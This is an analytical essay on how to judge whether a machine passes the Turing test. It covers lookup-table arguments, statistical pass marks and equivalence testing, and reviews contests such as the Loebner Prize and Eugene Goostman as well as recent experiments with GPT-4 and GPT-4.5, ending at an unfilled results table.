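Even a perfectly run series of tests would not expose Block's machine, which takes its replies from a stored table. Its programmers record every conversation that could fit into an hour of typing, provided at least one side makes sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha might give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is over.

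Block's machine would pass the thousandth test as easily as the first. Block still credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply beforehand. More trials can rule out luck, but this machine doesn't depend on luck. It has the capacity to produce sensible replies, and Block objects to how it produces them.

Block argues that the machine need only be logically possible, even if it would be too large to build. If intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing unintelligent could have that capacity, even in imagination. Block roughly estimates that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and that people exchange about 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Judges could also vary the length of the test unpredictably.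 Block accepts that the machine could only handle tests up to some maximum length, but points out that people have a limit too, since they couldn't pass a test that lasted 500 years.

Shieber grants the logical point and asks what a judge may conclude about machines that could actually exist. A machine that knew the questions in advance would need to store only their answers. But if the judge samples from all possible questions, success on the sample is evidence that the machine could have answered most of the others. A machine that relies on memory must therefore have stored replies to those as well, and that store grows exponentially, so it soon becomes too large to fit in the universe.

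Shieber calculates how long a conversation could get before a table covering every possible conversation of that length would no longer fit in the universe. A deliberately high estimate of the universe's storage capacity is 10<sup>200</sup> bits. A table that large could cover conversations of about 670 bits, the base-2 logarithm of its capacity. Written English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the limit would be about 800 words, or four minutes.

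*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) tightens the limit. Its revised calculation gives about 37 seconds for a store the size of the universe. The limit falls to 27 seconds because no signal can travel faster than light, so most of the store would be too far away to supply a reply during the conversation. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre could support a test of less than six seconds.

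Chutchev (2010), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, gives a purely logical proof of a related result. In this model, a machine fails only if the judge identifies it both when it sits on the left and when it sits on the right. The proof shows that for any fixed memory limit, some pair of judge and human partner can identify every machine within that limit. The pair succeeds mainly because the partner follows a procedure designed to eventually give an answer different from each such machine's. This setup is very different from an ordinary conversation, but the result supports the idea that limited memory leaves a machine open to detection.

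The storage argument seems to rule out a judge ever meeting a machine that has memorised a reply to everything. As Shieber acknowledges, it does not show that any machine that passes is intelligent. Block had already suggested a machine with a modest table of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's, which would aim only to do as well as most people. People misread questions, get bored and change the subject, so the machine could hide many of its gaps by doing the same. No law of physics prevents it from passing hundreds of short chats about the weather, and judges would need to ask about many other subjects to find what its table lacks.

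## Choosing the score that counts as a pass

Even a precise win rate doesn't settle whether the machine has passed. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54 per cent of two-player games, with a 95 per cent interval from 44 to 63 per cent. Researchers have used or proposed at least five pass marks, and GPT-4 does well by some and badly by others.

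| Pass mark | Reason for it | GPT-4's 54 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | Turing's forecast | Above the mark |
| 50 per cent | The score expected from guessing | No significant difference |
| The rate at which judges accept real people (here 67 per cent) | Equality with humans | Significantly below |
| A man's success at passing for a woman | Turing's original comparison | No such game in this experiment |
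| The score of a deliberately weak program (here ELIZA) | Shows how easily judges are fooled | Significantly above |

### Thirty per cent

A machine that fools judges in 30 per cent of games matches Turing's forecast. Turing never called that a pass, and Jones and Bergen doubt that it is an appropriate benchmark. Kabbach suggests that Turing wanted a reasonably challenging goal for a task then considered very hard. Some writers, including Hayes and Ford in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), reversed the forecast and reported that the machine would succeed 70 per cent of the time.

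Giunti thinks a 30 per cent pass mark is less arbitrary than it looks. If 50 per cent means equality with the human witness, a machine at 30 per cent has reached six tenths of that level, which Giunti considers a sufficient "degree of humanness". Six out of ten is the usual pass mark in Italian schools, but nothing in the imitation game makes it special. Judges catch a machine at this level in seven games out of ten, so they can clearly tell it from a person. Bad programs can also reach 30 per cent by luck. A crude chatbot that fools 23 per cent of judges has a 41 per cent chance of fooling at least three out of ten.

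### Fifty per cent and the human rate

In a three-player test, 50 per cent is both the score expected from guessing and the score at which the machine is as likely as the person to pass for human. A judge who calls one witness the machine must call the other human, so if the machine passes for human with probability *m*, the person does so with probability 1 − *m*. These probabilities are equal only when *m* is one half.

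Giunti points out that the reasoning behind a 50 per cent pass mark fails in a two-player test, where the judge meets people and machines in separate games and can accept both as human or reject both. Suppose judges accept real people 75 per cent of the time and the machine 50 per cent of the time. The machine has matched a coin toss but scores 25 percentage points below the people. If the judges are very suspicious, the same mark can fail a machine that does better than people. This would happen if they accepted real people 40 per cent of the time and the machine 45 per cent.

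Giunti therefore proposes an absolute criterion that works in both formats. A machine passes if judges are at least as likely to take it for human as they are a real person. In the three-player test this means a rate of 50 per cent or more, but in the two-player test the organisers must also measure how often judges accept real people as human. GPT-4's 54 per cent falls short by this criterion because judges accepted 67 per cent of real people, a statistically significant difference.

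A relative criterion measures how close the machine comes to the absolute mark. Giunti divides the machine's probability of passing for human by that mark. Turing's forecast gives 30/50, or 0.6. The machine accepted half the time by judges who accept people 75 per cent of the time scores 50/75, or about 0.67. GPT-4 scores 54/67, or about 0.81. For the ten games in which judges caught ChatGPT-4 nine times, the plausible range for this score is 0.02 to 0.88, which Giunti describes as anything from nearly total failure to very good performance.

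These ratios can make a machine look better than it is. A crude chatbot that wins 23 per cent of three-player games scores 0.46, which sounds almost half human, although judges identify it correctly in 77 per cent of games. In the two-player test, the ratio also hides differences between judges. One jury might accept 90 per cent of people and 60 per cent of machines, while a stricter one accepts 45 per cent of people and 30 per cent of machines. The ratio is 0.67 for both, but if half the witnesses are people, the first jury is right 65 per cent of the time and the second only 57.5 per cent. Reporting both acceptance rates is safer than reporting the ratio alone.

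Jones and Bergen question whether the human rate is a fair standard, since the machine has to deceive the judge while people need only be honest. However, on the website that hosted the 2023 experiment, some human witnesses pretended to be AIs, which lowered the score that GPT-4 had to reach. Kabbach adds that trying to seem normal makes people in the game behave differently than they usually would.

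The human rate also changes over time. When machines are poor, judges can easily recognise a person, but as machines improve, judges start to suspect real people too. A human rate from one year is therefore a bad pass mark for the next. Organisers need to measure the human rate in the same experiment as the machine's, with judges from the same population.

### Men pretending to be women

Turing's original comparison partly addresses the complaint about fairness, because the man in the party game has to deceive the judge just as the machine does. The pass mark is the score men achieve when they pretend to be women.

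On the literal reading of Turing's rules, the machine pretends to be a woman too, and the judge thinks one of the players is a man. Hayes and Ford find this version clever, since the judge is looking for differences between women and men and doesn't suspect a machine. Jones and Bergen see that as a weakness, because such a judge won't ask questions designed to expose a machine.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran the two games separately. In one, GPT-4-Turbo pretended to be a human, and judges knew they were looking for a computer. In the other, a man pretended to be a woman. The researchers recruited 210 people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand for 42 games of each kind. After excluding games with server faults or confused participants, they had 37 games of each kind, with 185 participants who each played once.

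The judge sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each witness, and could question them with no time limit. The judge gave a verdict by sticking a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other, or "Man" and "Woman" in the man-woman game. Everyone practised with the chat program first. The researchers kept computer scientists and philosophers out of the computer-human game, and psychologists out of the man-woman game, because Turing wanted judges who were not experts.

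Judges identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 28 to 59 per cent. That is not significantly different from guessing. In the computer game they were right in 36 of 37, or 97 per cent. (One sentence in the results section attaches these figures to the wrong games, but the abstract and the statistical tables show which is which.)

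GPT-4-Turbo won one game in 37 and would have failed at every pass mark in the table. It was already an old model when the paper appeared, and it was prompted to answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences. Temtsin and colleagues think the result may extend to other language models, but that is hard to reconcile with the 73 per cent that GPT-4.5 achieved in a three-player test with a different prompt and a five-minute limit.

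The man-woman game is more useful as evidence about the pass mark. The men fooled the judge in 57 per cent of games, with a confidence interval of 41 to 72 per cent. The interval excludes 30 per cent, so a machine that only met Turing's forecast would probably have fooled judges less often than these men did. But it includes 50 per cent, and Temtsin and colleagues say they have no statistical reason to prefer one benchmark to another. They accept that some researchers will choose 50 per cent because the man-woman game takes considerable effort, but they encourage future studies to include the game because it is closer to Turing's original ideas. They also suggest allowing about 44 minutes for each game, since the man-woman games lasted 24 minutes on average and the computer games 14.

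Anyone who wants to answer Turing's question as he put it should probably follow this advice, but 37 games give a very imprecise pass mark. A machine that fooled half its judges could be 9 points above the men's true rate or 22 points below it. The men's success also depends on how differently men and women write at one university, and it isn't obvious why a machine pretending to be human should have to match it. A chance baseline doesn't depend on local writing habits, and in a three-player test, a machine that scores at chance is already judged human as often as the human witness.

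### Experiments that find no difference

If the mark is equality, researchers usually declare a pass because they found no difference between the machine's score and the mark. Hayes and Ford consider this a basic error. They write that psychology students learn early "never to design an experiment to detect nothing". Here the null hypothesis, the assumption of no difference, is that judges can't tell the machine from a person. An experiment can provide strong evidence against that assumption, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, since someone might find one by looking harder or elsewhere.

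Hayes and Ford give an example from the man-woman game. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tend to use more colour words than men, such as crimson and scarlet where a man would just say red. A judge who knows this might catch a man who has fooled other judges. Later research could give judges more clues, so Hayes and Ford conclude that the game has no stable endpoint. A pass shows only that these judges did not find the difference with the questions they asked.

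A score near 50 per cent may mean that the machine is a good imitator. But judges who don't care, or don't know what to ask, will produce the same score by guessing. The researchers may also have run too few games to show that the judges can tell the machine from a person.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) handled the problem of too few games well in *Who are you?*. Judges had to tell someone they knew from an impersonator. In 30 rounds with human impersonators, they picked the right person 17 times. The team then used ten years of one researcher's messages to build an AI that impersonated him. In 20 rounds, his friends and colleagues chose him over the AI 13 times. In another ten rounds without him, they chose between the AI and a friend imitating him, and picked the AI seven times.

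None of these results differs significantly from chance. Wellyanto and colleagues say that their study could detect only large effects and that the figures are merely suggestive, rather than claiming that friends couldn't tell the author from a machine. The AI fooled judges in 7 of 20 rounds, which is compatible with a true rate from about 18 to 57 per cent. The human impersonators' 43 per cent is inside that range, so we can't tell from these results whether the AI was better or worse than they were.

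Hayes and Ford make two further objections that are less convincing. They argue that the experiment can test only for complete success, because a man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose. That may be true of a single game with a sharp judge, but over many games the win rate can take any value, and it separates poor imitators from better ones. They also say that half of humanity would fail, since the judge must call one of the players a machine. Kabbach replies that judges look for normal human behaviour rather than humanity itself, so a real person can lose without any paradox. Repeating the game also removes much of the difficulty, because two equally convincing people should each win about half of a long series, and a machine needs only the same rate to reach the 50 per cent mark.

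### A weak program as a control

Jones and Bergen try to rule out careless judging by including ELIZA, a program that judges ought to recognise as a machine. Before their 2024 experiment, they registered a rule that GPT-4 would pass only if ELIZA's success rate was significantly below 50 per cent and GPT-4's was not. If the judges had guessed at random, ELIZA would have done about as well as GPT-4. It did much worse, so the judges were using the conversations. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) applies the same rule to a three-player test.

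ELIZA's score can also serve as a low pass mark. People readily attribute human qualities to very simple programs, which is known as the ELIZA effect. A machine that does no better than ELIZA may owe all its success to this effect. Beating ELIZA is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't show that a machine does as well as people.

As a control, ELIZA shows only that the experiment can detect a large difference. Suppose judges play 25 three-player games against a crude chatbot, which they identify 77 per cent of the time, and another 25 against a better machine, which they identify 60 per cent of the time. The judges have about an 80 per cent chance of doing significantly better than guessing against the chatbot, but only about a 15 per cent chance against the better machine. That machine would therefore pass the registered rule about two times in three, even though judges can tell it from a person.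 It would fail more often in larger experiments, so the rule favours researchers who run small ones. Jones and Bergen concede that a critic can always demand a more challenging control. A program with a known win rate of about 40 per cent would better test whether an experiment can detect small differences.

Another way to avoid relying on a null result is to require a win rate significantly above 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen included this as a stronger test in 2025, and GPT-4.5 met it with both groups of judges. Giunti says that, if confirmed, this would be the first demonstrated pass by the absolute criterion. Too few games or random guessing could produce such a pass only by luck.

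However, requiring a win rate significantly above 50 per cent would be too strict as a general rule. A perfect imitator has a true win rate of exactly 50 per cent, so it would score significantly above that in only about one experiment in 40. If judges reliably choose the machine over the person as the human, they have found some difference between the two, even though they misinterpret it. GPT-4.5 passed for human more often than real people did, which is different from being indistinguishable from them.

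### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test addresses the null result by reversing the burden of proof. The researchers assume that judges' accuracy differs meaningfully from 50 per cent, then look for evidence against that assumption. They first have to decide how large a difference would matter. With a margin of 10 percentage points, accuracy between 40 and 60 per cent counts as equivalent to guessing.

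The standard method uses two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the judges' true accuracy is 40 per cent or lower, and the other that it is 60 per cent or higher. The researchers can claim equivalence only if they reject both. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives a simpler check with the same result. At the 5 per cent level, researchers can reject both hypotheses exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for accuracy lies entirely between 40 and 60 per cent. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 per cent error on its own side.

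Under this method, a small experiment can't earn a pass by being small. If judges are right in exactly five of ten games, the 90 per cent interval runs from about 22 to 78 per cent, far outside the margin. A sample-size formula from Zarathu, a statistics company, shows how many games are enough. For a machine whose true rate is 50 per cent, with a 10-point margin, a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, it gives:

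*N* = 0.5 × 0.5 × [(1.645 + 1.282) / 0.10]<sup>2</sup> ≈ 215

In an experiment of that size, judges would have to score between about 46 and 54 per cent to show equivalence. A 5-point margin requires about 857 games. If the judges' true accuracy is 53 per cent, even the 10-point margin requires more than 300 games, because the true rate is closer to one edge of the allowed range.

A two-player test needs even more games, because the human rate is also an estimate. If judges accept both people and machines 75 per cent of the time, Zarathu's formula for comparing two groups gives about 322 games with each. In UC Davis Health's example of the same calculation, a drug trial with an expected response rate of 85 per cent and a 10-point margin needs 219 patients in each group. The 2024 experiment had about 100 games with GPT-4, too few for this kind of comparison.

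Equivalence testing also prevents very large experiments from failing a machine over a trivial difference. In 10,000 games, judges who were right 51 per cent of the time would do significantly better than chance, but hardly anyone would care about one extra correct verdict in a hundred. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had this problem with more than 11,000 paired trials. It reported the smallest margin within which the data would show equivalence, so that readers could decide whether that margin was small enough.

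*BEAGLE* (2026) reports an equivalence test on human judgements of BEAGLE, an AI system that imitates students at work. In the study, 71 people judged whether records of work came from real students or from the system. They were right in 450 of 852 judgements (52.8 per cent), with a p-value of 0.053. That narrowly misses significance, but on its own it would be poor evidence that people can't tell the difference.

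The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test using sensitivity (d'), which measures how well judges separate two sources, regardless of how often they tend to answer "real". They measured a d' of 0.15 and chose a margin of 0.3, which corresponds to about 56 per cent accuracy. The test supported equivalence, with a p-value of 3.8 per cent, but it treated all 852 judgements as independent even though each person made 12 on average. The claim of equivalence is reasonable but fragile, because a correlation of only 0.05 between judgements by the same person would move the upper end of the confidence interval just past the margin.

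Researchers who adopt Giunti's absolute criterion need only one of the two tests, since a machine can't fail it by being too convincing. They must show that the machine's win rate is no more than 10 points below the mark, which takes about 155 games if the mark is 50 per cent and the machine's true rate equals it. In every version, the margin is a judgement about how large a difference matters. Researchers should choose it before they see the results, because a wide enough margin would make almost any machine count as equivalent to a person.

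### Harnad's objection to percentages

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that people who look for a pass mark misunderstand the test. In the Skywritings post *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* (2019), first written in response to a 2014 contest, Harnad argues that a machine must have the full verbal capacity of a real person. It should be able to correspond as a pen-pal, for a lifetime if necessary, without anyone being able to tell it from a person. Harnad therefore considers fooling some percentage of judges for five minutes a "meaningless" demographic fact, and Turing's 30 per cent a throwaway prediction.

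Harnad regards the test as a programme for cognitive science. He thinks researchers should build a system that can do everything a person can do, and that explaining how it works will then explain how the mind works. In his view, whether people can tell the system from a person matters only once it has those capacities. He quotes Turing's remark that it would be absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll.

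That remark was about polling people on what the words "machine" and "think" mean. A judge in the imitation game, unlike a poll respondent, can give a wrong answer. The organisers know which witness is the machine, so they can count the judge's errors, as they would when testing whether tasters can tell two wines apart. Turing imagined compiling such statistics.

Harnad's standard also requires statistics. Suppose a judge exchanges letters with a person and a machine for a year and then has to say which is which. If the machine is indistinguishable from the person, the judge has a 50% chance of naming the right one, so one correct verdict can't show that the machine failed. Nobody could test the null hypothesis, "indistinguishable to anyone, for a lifetime," on every judge and every conversation. Researchers can only test a sample and report how large a difference is still consistent with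 the results.

Harnad's objection is much stronger against a low pass mark and short conversations. A machine that loses 70 per cent of its games is distinguishable in the ordinary sense of the word, and five-minute games can't show what would happen in the second hour, however many are played. A statistical test can address both complaints by using long conversations, a pass mark set at equality and a narrow margin.

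Kabbach argues for averaging verdicts because each judge has a personal idea of what a normal human would say, formed by experience, and pooling many verdicts reduces the influence of any one judge. In Kabbach's example, someone suggested testing a machine with an allusion to "that September 11th thing", assuming a human would understand it. Another user replied that most people on Earth might not. Pooling can't correct a prejudice that all the judges share, however, and Kabbach warns that judges from rich Western countries may measure how well a machine imitates people like themselves.

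## Public contests decided by a pass mark

Before researchers ran controlled experiments on language models, programmers entered their chatbots in public contests with human judges. The organisers often released the transcripts. But each chatbot usually faced only a few judges, the rules kept changing, and the public heard only that a chatbot had won or passed.

### The Loebner Prize

The American businessman Hugh Loebner started the best-known contest, first held in 1991. That year the judges talked to one witness at a time and had to keep to a single topic with each, as Warwick and Shah note in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (2016). According to Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, each judge ranked all the witnesses from least to most human, and the program with the highest average rank won. Each judge also drew a line across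 the ranking to separate the supposed computers from the supposed people, which gave 100 verdicts.

A ranking produces a winner even when every entrant is unconvincing, so winning the annual prize is no evidence that a program came close to passing for a person. The line each judge drew between programs and people is more useful. Five of the ten judges put a program called PC Therapist on the human side. But with so few judges, the 95 per cent interval for that share runs from about 24 to 76 per cent, and the task is much easier when a program can be prepared for one topic.

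Loebner later offered $25,000 for a program that could fool half the judges in a text conversation, and the International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that nobody had won it. The BBC (2015) listed the rules of a later contest, in which judges questioned a program and a person side by side, and a program that fooled half the judges would win $100,000.

A small panel makes it easier for a weak chatbot to fool half the judges by luck. The Aperiodical, a mathematics website, describes four judges and four chatbots as typical for the Loebner Prize. A crude chatbot that fools 23 per cent of judges has about a 23 per cent chance of fooling at least two out of four. With four such entrants, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will do it. If panels were usually that small, most entrants were almost certainly worse than this, because the prize went unclaimed for years. The transcripts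 also suggest that entrants were weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those from the decade before 2000 show that fairly unsubtle questions exposed every program.

In 2008 the University of Reading hosted the contest, and the winning program, Elbot, convinced three of 12 judges that it was human, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Program Texts Its Way to Turing Test Award*. Shah and Warwick (2010) reviewed almost 100 results from the final in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* and found that no machine had reached 30 per cent. One more fooled judge would have raised Elbot's score from 25 to 33 per cent.

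### Eugene Goostman

Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko began developing the chatbot Eugene Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It imitates a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Veselov explained that a boy that age can claim to know anything, but gaps in his knowledge don't surprise people. His age and nationality also help excuse his bad English.

When the program has no good answer, it tends to change the subject or ask about the judge's job or home town. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), Shieber reproduces part of the program's conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Asked how many legs a camel has, the program replied "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?", and gave the same answer about an ant.

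Shieber thinks that a persona with built-in excuses makes the test too easy, and cites a parody by the AI pioneer John McCarthy. After someone published a program that imitated a paranoid patient, McCarthy proposed an electric typewriter as a model of infantile autism. In the parody, the typewriter only hums when someone types in a question, and no expert can tell its transcripts from those of real patients. If programmers may choose whom to imitate, they can choose someone from whom judges expect very little.

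In June 2012 Eugene Goostman won a contest at Bletchley Park. According to news reports, it fooled 29 per cent of the 30 judges. Huma Shah, one of the organisers, gives the figure as 29.17 per cent in *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014). No whole number of judges out of 30 produces that percentage, but seven out of 24 does, so the figure probably refers to 24 games. If so, one more mistaken verdict would have put the program above 30 per cent two years before its famous pass.

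The Bletchley Park organisers also compared games with and without a person alongside the machine. Shah, Warwick and colleagues report in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Machine Performance in Practical Turing Tests* that judges misclassified the machine in 8 of 60 games with a person (13 per cent) and in 7 of 30 games without one (23 per cent). They conclude that the direct comparison makes the test harder for machines. That is plausible, but two of the seven verdicts were "unsure". If those two are not counted as misclassifications, the rates are 13 and 17 per cent, and the samples are too small to establish a difference.

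### Ten judges out of thirty

Warwick and Shah ran another contest at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. Thirty judges each played five games, one against each of five programs, with a different hidden person as the other witness each time. Every judge met Eugene Goostman once, so its 30 verdicts came from 30 different people, which is a strength of the design. But the two conversations in each game shared five minutes. One judge, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, told Shieber that a judge might average only four or five exchanges with each witness.

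In *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman was the first computer program to pass the Turing Test, after ten judges failed to identify it as a machine. The university defined a pass as being mistaken for a human more than 30 per cent of the time, a figure taken from Turing's forecast.

Nine judges out of 30 would have been exactly 30 per cent, not *more* than 30 per cent, so the announcement depended on a single verdict. In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), Warwick and Shah changed the pass mark slightly to "30 % or more", which nine judges would have met. That is closer to Turing's wording, but an organiser should settle such details before the contest.

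The 95 per cent confidence interval for ten judges fooled out of 30 runs from about 19 to 51 per cent. A program that fools 20 per cent of judges on average would fool ten or more out of 30 about 6 per cent of the time, and one that fools 25 per cent would do so about 20 per cent of the time. The result is therefore fairly weak evidence that the program's true rate was above 30 per cent.

Eugene Goostman's result was also the best of five. Elbot scored 27 per cent, JFred 20, Ultra Hal 13 and Cleverbot 7, so the five programs averaged 20 per cent. If every program had a true rate of 20 per cent, the chance that at least one fooled ten or more judges would be about 27 per cent. With a true rate of 25 per cent, the chance would be about 67 per cent. Eugene Goostman probably was the best of the five, since it had also won in 2012, but some program was quite likely to pass even if none had a true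 rate as high as the pass mark.

Shieber objected that a machine passes only if judges do no better than chance, and these judges had correctly identified the program almost 70 per cent of the time. Twenty correct verdicts out of 30 look like a clear failure by that standard.

Thirty games are too few to confirm even that. If judges must choose between two witnesses and are right in 20 games out of 30, the two-sided p-value is about 10 per cent. A researcher who treats "no significant difference from guessing" as a pass could therefore have announced a pass too.

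### What the judges marked

The judges could answer "unsure" or give both witnesses the same mark, so they did not face a forced choice. Giunti argues that the contest was therefore a pair of two-player tests run in parallel rather than a three-player test. In that case, the program's score means little without the rate at which judges accepted real people, which Giunti points out Warwick and Shah do not report.

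Readers can work it out, though. In *Can machines think?* (2015), Warwick and Shah print the ten conversations with each judge's verdicts, and they also list the other games in which a judge was wrong or unsure about the person. Together these details account for all 30 games:

| Verdict on Eugene Goostman | Person marked human | Person marked unsure | Person marked machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 17 | 1 | 2 |
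| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Only six judges marked the program as human, and the other four the university counted were unsure. The program therefore convinced 20 per cent of the judges that it was human, not 33 per cent as the university stated.

The judges accepted the real person in 23 of the 30 games, or 77 per cent. On Giunti's relative measure, which divides the machine's rate by the human rate, the program scores 0.43 if "unsure" counts in its favour and 0.26 if it doesn't. Both are well below the 0.6 that Giunti derives from Turing's forecast.

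The table also allows a rough guess at the result of a forced choice. If each judge had picked the witness they rated as more human, they would have been right in 20 games and wrong in three. They rated both witnesses the same in the other seven, and if those had split evenly, the program would have won about 22 per cent of its games. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The comparison is loose, because those judges took part in a different experiment and expected different things from a machine, but it gives no reason to think that Eugene Goostman was much more convincing than ELIZA.

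### Warwick and Shah's defence

Warwick and Shah reply that they counted strictly. If they had counted every mistake about either witness, the program would have scored 13 out of 30, or 43 per cent. They chose the lower figure because they take Turing's "right identification" to concern only the machine. Their point is fair, but counting only verdicts of "human" would have been stricter still, and the program would have failed.

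They defend the pass mark and the five-minute limit by arguing that Turing gave no other figures. They concede that the sentence containing those figures reads more like a prediction, but treat it as sufficient guidance. They also say a test needs only a jury, not hundreds of judges, because Turing spoke of a jury in 1952. But Turing also wanted each jury to judge many times. If 12 jurors each judge once, a single verdict moves the score by more than eight percentage points.

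Their defence of the persona is better. They say that any machine imitating human conversation needs some character, and that in most of the ten conversations the program did not reveal what its character was based on. The judges' notes partly support them. One judge took the program for an adult native speaker of English, so posing as a foreign child can't explain that verdict. But four of the six judges who marked it as human thought it was a non-native speaker, which suggests that its odd English counted against it less than it otherwise would have.

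Warwick and Shah also complain that critics chat online with a program they already know is a machine, then declare that it obviously is one. A judge in the contest has to find out, and may be distracted by a dull human witness. One hidden person sent only two replies in five minutes, and the judge marked that person as a machine. People can also misremember how well they judged. According to Warwick and Shah, an Oxford philosophy professor and some students wrote that they had easily told people from machines in nine tests in 2008, although they had been right in only five.

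Warwick and Shah claim less for a pass than many of their critics assume. They deny that the test measures human-level intelligence and say that a pass shows only an ability to communicate. Even this claim seems too strong, since they accept that a program that stays silent could pass.

A contest like this can show that a program made largely of stock replies sometimes gets past a judge, and its transcripts help explain how. It can't measure the program's success rate precisely or show much about progress from one event to the next. Warwick and Shah see "a steady improvement" in the best machine's performance from 2008 to 2014, but a program that never improved might also score 25, 29 and 33 per cent in such small samples. Changes of format can matter far more. Cleverbot scored 7 per cent at the Royal Society in 2014, whereas a version of it received 59 per cent of 1,334 votes at a festival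 in 2011. Those votes included some from an audience as well as the 30 judges, so they were not 1,334 separate trials.

### Human players in the BotPrize

The BotPrize, a contest for programs that play video games, avoided one weakness of the Royal Society event by publishing a score for human players. Philip Hingston of Edith Cowan University in Australia proposed it in 2008. People and bots fought each other in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*, with chat disabled, and judges rated how human each player seemed. In the first contest, judges rated no bot higher than any of the people.

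In 2012 two bots won, each with a humanness rating of about 52 per cent, while the human players averaged only 41.4 per cent. A team at the University of Texas at Austin based one of the bots partly on recorded human play. The other, by the doctoral student Mihai Polceanu, copied its opponents' behaviour.

The 52 per cent score is misleading without the human score, because the bots did better than the people. A pass mark of 50 per cent would have failed the average human player. The low human score also suggests that the judges found it hard to recognise a person from movement and shooting alone. The human players had little reason to help the judges, because they were trying to win the match rather than prove they were human.

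The rating also did not measure how well the bots played. The organisers chose people of moderate skill and wanted bots that behaved like them. A bot with perfect aim might have won every match without winning the prize, because no human plays that well.

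## Controlled experiments with language models

The Royal Society contest produced 30 verdicts on each program. In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs put a similar game on a public website and collected more than ten million verdicts in a month. A player exchanged messages for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, then guessed which it was (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023, *Human or Not?*). Players had 20 seconds and at most 100 characters for each message, so each side usually sent four or five. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. Each bot's prompt gave it a name, a job, a temperament and sometimes bad spelling.

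Players recognised bots 60 per cent of the time and people 73 per cent of the time, or 68 per cent overall. With this many games the statistical margin of error is tiny, but it is hard to say what the figures measure. The 60 per cent is an average over many different bots, and some players pretended to be bots, which probably lowered the 73 per cent. The three percentages imply that only about two games in five involved a bot, so a player who always answered "human" would have been right in about 60 per cent of games, not much worse than the 68 per cent that players achieved.

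"Human or Not?" had no weak program for comparison, so inattentive players could have produced much of the result. Jones and Bergen made this criticism in 2023, when they ran their own test on a public website. With one of the prompts from "Human or Not?", GPT-4 convinced judges it was human in only 21 per cent of 43 games, about the same as ELIZA's 22 per cent.

Their website also favoured the AI witnesses with the best record so far, so a prompt with an unlucky start had few further games in which to recover. The low scores are therefore less reliable than the high ones. Even so, small changes seem to have affected the results a great deal. The best GPT-4 prompt won half of its games at one randomness setting, but only 30 per cent of 80 games at a lower one.

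*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a 2024 randomised experiment in which GPT-4 was judged to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people, 50 per cent for the older GPT-3.5 and 22 per cent for ELIZA. The researchers had predicted that GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

GPT-3.5's score shows the risk of comparing one experiment with another. On the 2023 website, it had won only 14 per cent of 28 games with nearly the same prompt, and the rise to 50 per cent is much too large to put down to chance. The researchers had moved to a newer version of the model and replaced visitors from social media with paid online workers, and nobody can tell how much each change contributed. ELIZA scored 22 per cent both times, so the new judges were not simply easier to fool.

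Temtsin and colleagues report that in a follow-up with students, judges correctly identified GPT-4o in only 24 per cent of 63 two-player games. It therefore passed for a person about three times out of four.

### The three-player experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in PNAS in May 2026, reports experiments with the three-player game by the team that ran the two-player studies. The team first ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, whose average age was 21. They then repeated it with 158 people, whose average age was 39, from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

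Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes in total. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed would not reveal it. The judge then decided which witness was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges got no feedback after each round on whether they had been right. A typical round lasted about four minutes, with roughly eight messages in each conversation.

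The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B with two prompts each. In the plain prompt, they told the model it was about to take part in a Turing Test and should convince the judge it was human. They also gave it the rules, recent news and facts the other players would know, such as the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added a character, a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o got only the plain prompt.

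Before the experiment, the researchers tried five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory study and picked the best performers. They then tested these with new judges and hypotheses registered in advance, so any luck in the first study could not carry over into the second.

| Machine | Students: won–lost | Online workers: won–lost | Win rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
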